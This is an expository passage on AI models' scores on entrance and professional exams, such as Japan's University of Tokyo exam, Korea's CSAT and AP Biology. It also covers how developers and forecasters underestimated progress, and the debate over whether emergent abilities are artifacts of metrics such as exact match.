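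Nagase's staff typed out the questions, supplied the figures as images, and wrote their own model answers and marking scheme that day. LifePrompt converted whole papers into images. The two sets of results can be compared roughly by removing the common test from LifePrompt's totals. GPT-5.2 scored about 97% on the common test, which is worth some 107 of the 110 points in the university's formula. That leaves about 345 out of 440 on the humanities papers (78%) and 396 on the science papers (90%). Nagase's figure for the humanities is a little higher, but its figure for the sciences must be a little lower, because GPT-5.2 came third in Nagase's test and first in LifePrompt's. The other two models were newer versions, which may explain the change in order. Neither test supports a precise ranking, but GPT-5.2 scored far above the passing mark in both.

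Nagase also sells AI-based teaching, so it too has a stake in the results, but it reported weaknesses in some detail. The models struggled to read geometric figures. When a question asked for a region to be drawn on a plane, Claude worked out the formulas but could not draw the region. In Japanese history, candidates have to read historical sources and restate what they show in historians' terms, but the models tended just to summarise them.

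### When the ability appeared

The table shows LifePrompt's results on the University of Tokyo exam alongside ChatGPT's scores on the common test, in the subjects that applicants to Humanities I usually choose.

| Year | University of Tokyo exam | Science mathematics (out of 120) | Common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 fails | not reported | 66% |
| 2025 | o1 passes | 38 | 91% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 beats the best human entrants | 120 | 97% |

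Judged by passes and fails, the ability appeared between 2024 and 2025. As with the bar exam, pass/fail results obscure partial ability. A model that failed the entrance exam for every division of the University of Tokyo could already answer two-thirds of the common test correctly. That was still weak for this university, where the average applicant to Humanities I in 2024 had scored 724 out of 900, or 80%.

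ChatGPT's score on the common test rose by 25 points in the first year and by 6 in the second. Progress was nearly as fast in the second year when measured by the share of marks lost, which fell from 34% in 2024 to 9% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. ChatGPT lost roughly a quarter as many marks in 2025 as in 2024, and a third as many in 2026 as in 2025. The point gains look like a jump followed by a slowdown, but a model at 91% can gain only nine more points.

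Obunsha reports that human averages fell in 2026, mainly because Japanese, informatics, physics and one of the mathematics papers were harder, so easier papers do not explain the latest gain. Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% across 15 subjects, against an estimated human average of 58.1%. It got full marks in nine subjects and did worst in Japanese, with 90%. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) cites Kawai Juku's estimate that a human applicant needed 89% for an even chance of getting into Humanities I. A score of 97% is well above that, but a near-perfect common test does not guarantee admission, because the university's own exam counts for four-fifths of the total.

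The sharpest change is in science mathematics, where the score rose from 38 to 120 a year after the first pass. Nagase considered the 2026 science paper harder than usual, which makes the rise more striking. Part of the rise may come from better written explanations, because the exam gives marks for the argument as well as the result. The Kawai Juku teachers criticised o1's answers for mistakes in the written explanations and for leaving out steps, but in 2026 they found GPT-5.2's answers much closer to model solutions. A model that explains its reasoning better can gain many points without solving many more problems. The published reports do not give the number of correct final answers in both years, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

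The breakthrough thus came in 2025 if measured by admission and in 2026 if measured by mathematics. With one new model a year, even gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump. The Todai Robot's 55% in 2016 is not comparable with these results, because the robot was a different kind of system and took a mock version of an older exam.

### Scale and reasoning

Unlike GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking are reasoning models. The change from fail to pass therefore coincides with a change in method and cannot be attributed to scale alone.

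In *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?*, Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025) tested successive OpenAI models on puzzles that combine images with logical or step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from one model to the next and improved markedly from the GPT series to o1. But o1 used about 750 times as much computation as GPT-4o and still had trouble with simple puzzles that required abstract reasoning. If the entrance exams followed the same pattern, part of the gain between 2024 and 2025 came from using far more computation on each answer.

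The Japanese results show that general models came to pass an exam that a dedicated research project had failed to pass, and that they did so on questions they could not have memorised. Like GPT-4's exam table, the results can't show whether the ability is emergent in the 2022 sense, because the models differ in more than size.

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo that people and AI should not compete on the same playing field, because AI excels at absorbing huge amounts of existing data. GPT-5.2 got full marks in mathematics but a quarter of the marks in world history, which gives his objection some support.

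### South Korea's CSAT in November 2026

South Korean pupils take the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) every November. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes how the Korea Times tested an AI tool on that year's papers. The newspaper used all 28 English reading questions, leaving out the listening part, and 46 mathematics questions from the common section and three optional sections. It checked the answers against the official key.

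| Model | English (out of 28) | Mathematics (out of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid version | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity, free version | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, free version | 28 | 32 |

Claude answered every question correctly after a single short request to solve them. It estimated afterwards that this had taken less than five minutes. The formulas in the file were garbled, so it converted the pages into images and read them. For two probability questions with many possible combinations, it wrote a small program to check its answers.

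Perplexity, an AI search service, made only one mistake, on the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism, and left two questions blank because it could not read a chart and a graph. ChatGPT gave two wrong answers in mathematics and marked 12 as unconfirmed. Its score was 94% (32 of 34) if those 12 are excluded, but only 70% (32 of 46) if they are counted as wrong. As with ChatGPT's unclear answers on the medical exam, the score depends heavily on how one counts such answers.

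Jung warns that this was not a controlled ranking. The times were approximate, and the models did not all use the same settings or tools. Human candidates also cannot write programs during the exam. LifePrompt blocked web searches, but the article does not mention a similar block, and the official answers were public by the time it appeared. Claude's account of its working makes copying seem unlikely, but a model's account of its own working is not strong evidence.

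The most useful result may be the gap between paid and free models. On the same mathematics paper, a paid model answered every question correctly, while a free one answered fewer than three-quarters correctly. Someone who had tried only the free version of ChatGPT would have underestimated what AI could do in November 2026.

### China's gaokao and India's JEE

Researchers also worked on China's entrance exam, the gaokao, before large language models arrived. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* mentions a smaller counterpart to the Todai Robot project, with papers from 2016 and 2017. By 2023, a general model, GPT-4, could score 92.5% on gaokao English, according to the paper that introduced AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions. Meta later found almost all of AGIEval in its own training text.

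India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, was much harder for GPT-4. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, collected 515 mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from past papers. GPT-4 was the best model they tried, but it solved fewer than 40% of the problems, even when it wrote out its reasoning and the researchers combined several attempts at each. It made algebra mistakes, failed to turn ideas into the right equations and did not always recall the relevant concept.

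Both collections consist of past papers, so a model may have memorised some of the answers, which is less likely with a new exam. If GPT-4 had seen some of the JEE problems in training, its true ability was even lower than its score indicates.

The JEE also deducts marks for wrong answers, so a sensible candidate leaves a question blank when the risk is too high. GPT-4 could not judge that risk when the researchers explained the rule in the prompt. They got better results by asking it each question several times and accepting an answer only if enough attempts agreed.

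## The AP Biology test and what developers expected

In June 2022, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in biology. He expected this to take two or three years. In early September, OpenAI brought an early version of GPT-4 to his house, and it got the top grade.

Gates has told the story at least three times, and Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, has described his own part in it. The surprise is therefore unusually well documented, although both men were speaking after the event.

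### Gates's challenge

Gates first told the story in his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*. Fortune covered it on 21 March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release, in Prakash's *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*. Gates had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016, and he challenged them to train a model to pass the exam by answering questions it had not been specifically trained for. He chose biology because he thought the exam tests critical thinking as well as recall of facts.

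He was blunter when he talked to Khan on his podcast, *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023). He had thought the models OpenAI kept showing him were "kind of an idiot savant" with no practical use, and he told the company he would ignore them until one got a 5, the highest grade. He assumed this would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria.

Gates gave a fuller reason in 2025 on a Microsoft Research podcast. He said that a person who reads a biology book can use the knowledge to pass a test and also to develop new medicines. He had doubted that a language model could learn in that sense, even after seeing GPT-3. A score of 5 would convince him that a model had stored biological knowledge in a form it could use.

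About thirty people attended the demonstration in September. The model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, then answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the test a 5. Afterwards somebody asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

The real exam has the same format, and each of its two parts counts for half the marks. The model's 59 correct answers gave it nearly half of all the marks, so it could probably have got a 5 with fairly ordinary written answers. The grade therefore depends less on one expert's judgement than GPT-4's bar exam result does.

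| | Essay, March 2023 | Podcast, August 2023 | Podcast, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | pass the exam | get a 5 | get a 5 |
| Time Gates expected | two or three years | three years | not "very quickly" |
| Time it took | a few months | June to early September | about six months |
| Result | 59 of 60, and a 5 overall | not given | most questions right, one totally wrong |

The three versions agree on the main points. The latest version's figure of six months is probably a slip of memory, since both earlier versions put the demonstration in September. The wrong answer is consistent with the score of 59. Gates recalled in 2025 that the model got it wrong because it was weak in mathematics, and that the guests at first assumed the mistake was theirs because the model was so good.

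His forecast is harder to check. All three versions date from after the demonstration, and a longer forecast makes a better story. But Gates has little reason to make up a wrong forecast, and he has never claimed that he expected a quick result.

The exam table OpenAI published in March 2023 makes the achievement look like a smaller step. GPT-4 scored a 5 in AP Biology, but GPT-3.5 scored a 4, a grade that starts at the 62nd percentile of candidates. A 3 generally counts as a pass, so GPT-3.5 would have met the challenge as worded in the essay and fallen one grade short of the version in the podcasts. Gates did not have this table in June 2022. If he had known that an existing model could already get a 4, or soon would, he might have allowed much less than three years for the last grade.

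### Whether OpenAI trained for the exam

Gates required the model to answer questions it had not been trained for. Khan's account raises some doubt about whether OpenAI met this condition.

According to Khan, OpenAI contacted him a couple of weeks before it finished the first training of its new model. It said it wanted the model to be very good at AP Biology, and he later learned that this was because of Gates. OpenAI asked whether it could use Khan Academy's large library of AP Biology questions to "either evaluate or train" the model. In return, Khan might get access to the model.

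Two weeks later, OpenAI showed Khan an AP Biology question. He thought the answer was C, and the model also chose C. It explained its choice and what was wrong with the other options, then wrote ten similar questions, which Khan considered good. OpenAI confirms on its page about Khan Academy that the school began testing OpenAI's newest model in 2022.

Khan doesn't say whether OpenAI used the library's questions only to test the model or also to train it. If only to test it, the condition holds. If OpenAI also trained the model on them, the result is much weaker evidence of an ability that nobody had trained for. OpenAI's statement that it did no specific training for the exams refers to the tests in its March 2023 report, and the model at Gates's house was an earlier version. Training on the questions could not explain GPT-4's results in law or wine theory, so some broad ability to pass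 exams would remain.

However OpenAI used the questions, AP Biology is a poor example of an unintended ability. Gates had set the company a specific test and a required grade, and it had a reason to impress him. The case is interesting because Gates badly misjudged how long OpenAI would take, even though he had followed the company for six years and had seen its models before the public did.

### What people at the AI companies expected

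Four months before Gates set his challenge, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers could use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss, but could not predict which specific things the model would be able to do. The researchers called this combination paradoxical. They expected surprises, including harmful ones, but did not claim to know what those would be.

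The researchers also tested whether language models could work as recommendation systems, a job normally done by specialised software. The models did this better as they got larger, despite having very little explicit training data for it, which the researchers called surprising.

OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's score on a programming test before training ended, and most were accurate. But it acknowledged in its report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

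Sébastien Bubeck, now a research lead at OpenAI, was a mathematician at Microsoft in 2022. He told the Microsoft Research podcast that GPT-3 had seemed to him to parrot the web. In 2021, an OpenAI image generator changed his mind in part. It drew an avocado chair when asked for one, so he concluded that it had some grasp of what a chair and an avocado are. He still believed that models of this type could not reason, and he spent a year trying to prove mathematically that they never would. He then showed Gates and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research a problem that he said no language model could solve. Gates suggested trying the model he had recently seen at his house, and it solved the problem immediately.

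Bubeck's account is also a recollection from about three years later, but he had spent a year working on the basis of his belief, which makes the account more credible than a remark remembered from a conversation. Gates was wrong about when it would happen, whereas Bubeck had thought it impossible.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told CBS in April 2023 that people in the field call these systems a "black box". He meant that nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. This differs somewhat from being surprised by the answer, because a developer may predict that a model will pass an exam without knowing how it does so.

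The table sorts these statements by whether they came before the result. It includes the forecast by Bommarito and Katz, the law professors who tested GPT-3.5 on the bar exam.

| Who | When they said it | What they expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | February 2022, before GPT-4 | abilities that nobody could name in advance | right, but very general |
| Bommarito and Katz | December 2022, before GPT-4's release | a pass on the bar exam's multiple-choice part, possibly within 18 months | right, in under three months |
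| OpenAI | before GPT-4's training ended | certain scores on a programming test | mostly right |
| Gates | March 2023, looking back | two or three years for AP Biology | wrong |
| Khan | August 2023, looking back | little use for such models at his school | wrong |
| Bubeck | 2025, looking back | no reasoning, ever | wrong |

The failed expectations in the table all come from memory, while the recorded ones all held up. This does not mean that developers usually foresee what their models will do. OpenAI chose to predict a score that it had a method for predicting, and Ganguli and colleagues made a prediction that would have been hard to prove wrong. People also remember and retell their surprises more often than the times when nothing surprised them. A fairer measure of surprise would require forecasts that somebody else chose and wrote down in advance.

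### The Bengali claim

The best-known claim of a surprising ability is weaker than Gates's. In a report on Google's AI work, broadcast on 16 April 2023, the narrator of the CBS programme "60 Minutes" said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody had expected (Rev, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*). His example was a Google program that adapted on its own after someone prompted it in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know".

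James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that, after very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali". The claim that the program had never been trained on the language came from the narrator, not Manyika. Quartz soon combined the two statements, reporting that Manyika had discussed how a system taught itself Bengali without being trained to know it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the program's training data contained Bengali text. She also told BuzzFeed News that the claim about translating "all of Bengali" was unsubstantiated, and asked what it meant and how Google had tested it.

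A Google spokesperson defended the claim to BuzzFeed News, saying the company had trained the model, PaLM, to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali. The spokesperson said PaLM had not been trained to translate, or to carry information from one language to another while answering questions, and had "learned these emergent capabilities on its own".

Anyone could have checked the narrator's version. Google's researchers had listed the languages in the training data a year earlier, in the paper that introduced PaLM (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022). About 78% of the text was English and about 0.026% was Bengali. The whole collection had 780 billion tokens, so the Bengali part came to

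780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 200 million tokens.

That is a tiny share, but 200 million tokens would fill hundreds of books, even if a model needs several tokens for one Bengali word. CBS was therefore wrong to say the program was not trained to know Bengali.

The spokesperson's version is easier to defend. Training a model on text in a language doesn't necessarily train it to translate that language, and it would be interesting if PaLM had learned to translate from separate texts in Bengali and English. But the list of languages doesn't show whether the Bengali text included side-by-side English translations, which many websites have. If it did, this would be an example of developers not knowing about relevant material in their data, as Rogers and Luccioni describe.

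Google's staff may well have been surprised. Someone who knew that only one token in about 4,000 was Bengali could reasonably have expected poor translations. The surprise would then be that so little text was enough, which is a more modest discovery than finding that a machine had learned a language from nothing.

### Why developers are surprised

New abilities can surprise even developers who forecast the loss correctly, for several reasons.

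**The loss is an average.** Suppose that a task accounts for a share w of the tokens. The total loss is then

L = w × L_task + (1 − w) × L_rest.

Suppose a task accounts for one token in 10,000, and the probability a model assigns to the right token rises from 1% to 90%. The penalty on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the total loss falls by only 0.0001 × 4.5, or 0.00045. A developer could therefore predict the total loss correctly to three decimal places without knowing that the model was about to master the task.

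Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a particular day. In one of their examples, Google models of increasing size wrote computer programs. The share of programs that solved the problem rose very little as the models grew about a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. The overall loss showed no unusual change at that doubling.

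**The training program of a language model contains no list of skills.** Its developers therefore can't know what the model will do in the way that a programmer who writes a chess program knows it will play chess. The step that teaches the model to continue "peanut butter and" with "jelly", Manyika's example on CBS, also teaches it to continue a French sentence with its translation, or a list of symptoms with a diagnosis, if the training text does so. What the model can learn depends on that text, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of it. No engineer had set the model the task of writing new biology questions, as it did for Khan, but the web has many pages on which one exam question follows another.

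**Nobody knows about an ability until someone tries it.** A model accepts any text as input, so no test can cover everything it might do. Ganguli and colleagues point to AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right input could get it to discuss any topic, so the makers had in effect given the public access to all of GPT-3 when they meant to offer a storyteller.

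The researchers then gave models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would commit another crime. They chose this task because they thought no one should use a language model for it, and they wanted to show how a harmful ability can develop without anyone looking for it.

The credits of OpenAI's GPT-4 report list 16 people under "Novel capability discovery", separately from the staff who worked on predicting capabilities. The report doesn't describe what those 16 people found. Khan describes a similar search, a hackathon in which about 40 of his staff tried out the model in secret. Every ten minutes or so they thought of something else it could do, such as debating with a pupil or speaking as a historical figure. The model already had these abilities before the hackathon, but nobody had asked it to use them.

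**People find better ways to use a model after it has been trained.** *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" before an existing OpenAI model's answers raised its score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model's parameters were the same in both tests. Anyone who had tested it earlier in the usual way would have concluded that it could hardly do such problems.

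This was one of the early demonstrations of chain of thought, which researchers discovered well after GPT-3's release in 2020. The technique kept producing surprises. Khan's team had trouble getting GPT-4 to judge whether a pupil's mathematics was right. According to Khan, its mathematics improved dramatically when they told it to write out its own reasoning, hidden from the pupil, before responding.

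A developer who forecasts a model's score by extrapolating from smaller models assumes that people will keep using models in the same way. If somebody finds a better way the following year, the forecast can be far too low even if the developer predicted the effect of scale exactly.

### Forecasts written down in advance

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose blog post gave Wei and colleagues their idea of emergence, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model had scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the forecasts with the actual scores.

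| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters expected the MATH score to almost double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected AI to reach 50% until 2025. However, progress was slower than they had predicted on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

The MATH record came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) tested three sizes of the model. For the last row of the table, the model attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer.

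| MATH score | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one answer | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common answer | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

No row shows a sharp change. The scores rise at every step, and for Minerva the second step is smaller than the first. Even the smallest Minerva model, with a single answer per problem, did better than the forecasters had expected of any model. The forecasters had underestimated the gains from better training text, written-out reasoning and a vote among many answers, rather than overlooked a critical size at which mathematical ability appears. At 540 billion parameters, these changes raised the score from 8.8% to 50.3% without making the model larger.

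The best published score jumped overnight when Google published Minerva on June 30, 2022. The jump reflected the timing of publication, and it would have been smaller if Google had published its intermediate results.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise that summer, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were experts on AI and other risks, and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what happened.

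| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every question, though still not well. Four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would probably have missed all of them. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out. But the forecasters were careful, had good records and had time to argue with each other, and they still underestimated progress, as Steinhardt's forecasters had.

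The olympiad forecasts were the most strikingly wrong. The typical superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point short of gold.

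## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the choice of metric

The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 underestimated how fast scores would rise. Wei and colleagues made the narrower claim that, on some tasks, a larger model's success cannot be predicted from the scores of small models. Their first example is arithmetic.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, so the models differ mainly in size. Wei and colleagues report that scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication stay close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of the model with 13 billion parameters, and then rise sharply. Google's LaMDA models show the same pattern, but the rise comes only at 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

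*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had already pointed out "a significant jump" between OpenAI's two largest models. The table shows the three-digit addition scores, which Ganguli and colleagues discuss and Berti and colleagues quote.

| GPT-3 model | Training compute (FLOP) | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 1% |
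| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80% |

The second step in compute is nearly fourteenfold, compared with twofold for the first. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model in that gap, so these scores can't show how suddenly the ability appeared within it.

### BIG-bench and the survey of 2022

The arithmetic test is part of the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench). 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The tasks range from unscrambling words to finding checkmate in one move.

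Two of the survey's authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand according to how scores changed with scale. These are the totals of their lists.

| Pattern | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 | unit conversion, object counting |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | modified arithmetic, word unscrambling |
| Emergent only with PaLM | 42 | English proverbs, logical fallacies |
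| No model better than chance | 45 | sudoku, checkmate in one |
| Other, such as too noisy or worse with scale | 40 | spelling bee, movie recommendation |

About a third of the tasks count as emergent. The share is highest among tasks about analogies, word senses and truthfulness, and relatively low in arithmetic and mathematics, which the researchers had not expected.

Small differences between tasks can change the result. The arithmetic test with the famous jump appears in the lists as "modified arithmetic". Five versions of a task called "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, and one called just "arithmetic" had already emerged at one billion parameters. Sorting tasks into smooth and emergent also involved judgement. Wei and colleagues list a task on the periodic table as smooth, while Schaeffer and colleagues present it as a published example of emergence.

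The survey covers other benchmarks and techniques too. Its threshold for an ability is the size of the smallest model that showed it.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written steps, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
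| Benefiting from training on instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to questions chosen to mislead GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

The first row shows how much a threshold depends on the method. In models trained to write out their steps, doing so began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters. GPT-3, which had no such training, needed thousands of times as many parameters to do shorter sums.

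### How exact match produces a jump

The usual metric for arithmetic is exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Wei and colleagues warned in their survey that this can make many small improvements look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues later built a mathematical model of this effect and tested it.

Their model starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For illustration they use the curve

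loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Reversing this gives

p = exp(−loss),

so p rises smoothly too. Now suppose the answer has L tokens (L stands for length here, not loss), and the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, independently of the others. Exact match requires all of them to be right:

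exact match ≈ p^L.

The expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two formulas give these results.

| Chance of each correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, and again from the second to the third, p rises by 0.2 and the number of wrong tokens falls by one. Exact match rises by 14 points in the first step and 42 in the second. Longer answers delay the rise further. At p = 0.9, a model gets 90% of one-token answers right but only 35% of ten-token answers.

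The usual metric for multiple-choice questions has a threshold, even though the answers aren't long. If a model's probability for the right option on a two-option question rises from 45% to 55%, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that GPT-3's loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly with size, which supports the first step of the argument for arithmetic. But it also describes "phases of learning". When researchers asked who the first and second presidents of the United States were, the smallest models gave little probability to the right names. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only still larger ones distinguished between the two. Loss can therefore improve smoothly while a model's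 answers change in a way that most people would call qualitative.

As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption that tokens are right or wrong independently is false. For example, one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, exact match is higher than p^L and the curve is less steep. In the extreme case, a model gets either all five tokens right or all five wrong, and exact match equals p.

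### Zeros on a short test

A test with few questions makes the jump look sharper still. Suppose a small model can solve one problem in a thousand. The chance that it gets every question wrong on a test of 200 is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so in about four cases out of five the chart will show a score of exactly zero. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same model would get about ten right, and a zero would be almost impossible.

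The difference between a score of 0% and 0.1% matters a great deal to a forecaster, even though it has no practical importance. If the answers have five tokens, a score of 0.1% implies that the model gets each token right with probability p of about 0.25, since 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001. If each token is a single digit, that is well above the 0.1 expected from random guessing, and a score of zero would hide this progress.

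Schaeffer and colleagues mention a third cause, having too few large models. The gap between GPT-3's two largest sizes is an example.

### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

The researchers first tested their explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, after showing them two solved examples. They scored the same answers in two ways.

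Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Since only the scoring had changed, it must account for the difference between the two curves.

Next, the researchers generated more test problems and went back to exact match. With the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as the formula p^L predicts.

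Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, because the chart of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much room as one from 0.1% to 1%. On an ordinary axis, the models still go from below 10% to nearly 100% in one step. They also see irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves, and object that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match with their formula, without error bounds or a statistical test.

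The complaint that a logarithmic axis obscures the sharp rise in exact-match accuracy is correct. But the axis is useful for checking whether the small models' scores lie on a regular curve. If they do, the rise can be both steep and predictable.

The choice of models is a more serious weakness. At the time, OpenAI offered the public four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues place the threshold for three-digit sums. Four data points with a 26-fold gap between the last two can rule out some kinds of jump, but they are weak evidence that a curve is smooth.

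### Metrics across BIG-bench

Google had not opened its models to outsiders, so the researchers broadened their test by analysing published BIG-bench results. They argued that emergence should appear under all reasonable metrics if it is a property of models and tasks, but be concentrated in a few if the metrics cause it.

They measured jumps with a formula from the BIG-bench paper:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared difference between neighbouring models).

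The emergence score is positive if the model with the highest result is larger than the model with the lowest. If four models, from smallest to largest, get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the score is 3, which is the 30-point range divided by the 10-point gap between successive models. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench showed possible emergence by this measure.

Berti and colleagues say the researchers counted a result as emergent only if its score exceeded 100, and they consider this threshold far too strict. Their counterexample is a series of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The differences are 5, 10 and 70, and the median of their squares is 100. The score is the total rise, 85, divided by the square root of that median, 10, which gives 8.5. A jump of 70 points would therefore not count as emergent.

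The formula has this weakness because it mainly rewards flatness before the jump. A series of 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 90% ends at the same level but scores 178. Rewarding flatness is somewhat reasonable, since the 2022 definition requires small models to be near chance, and a series that doubles from 5% to 10% to 20% gives some warning. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but their own example would still fail. Most people would still call the last step in that example a jump, so a formula that ranks it so low is a poor test for sharpness.

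The objection weakens the overall result less, because Schaeffer and colleagues used both the formula and Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent tasks, which involves no such threshold. In the list, emergence appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice marking and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks used these two metrics. If most did, most emergent cases would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. A better test is to change the metric while keeping the task and the model the same. The researchers did this for LaMDA, whose answers are public. Jumps that appeared under multiple-choice marking disappeared under the Brier score, on three tasks by Berti and colleagues' count.

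Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be due to chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They count about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at about a million. Multiplying their figures gives 88,000, which is still a large number.

### Jumps in image models

As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, no one had reported sudden abilities in image models, so they tried to produce some by changing only the metric.

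One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly once networks reached a certain size.

In two other experiments, accuracy at classifying single handwritten characters rose steadily with network size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified a whole group of characters correctly, scores appeared to jump, for the same reason as in five-digit sums.

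These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying performance is smooth, but they don't establish that metrics created the jumps in language models. The rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA answers are the relevant evidence on that question.

### Whether partial credit measures arithmetic

Jason Wei replied to the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He thinks exact match is what people ultimately want for many tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit seems unhelpful to him, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

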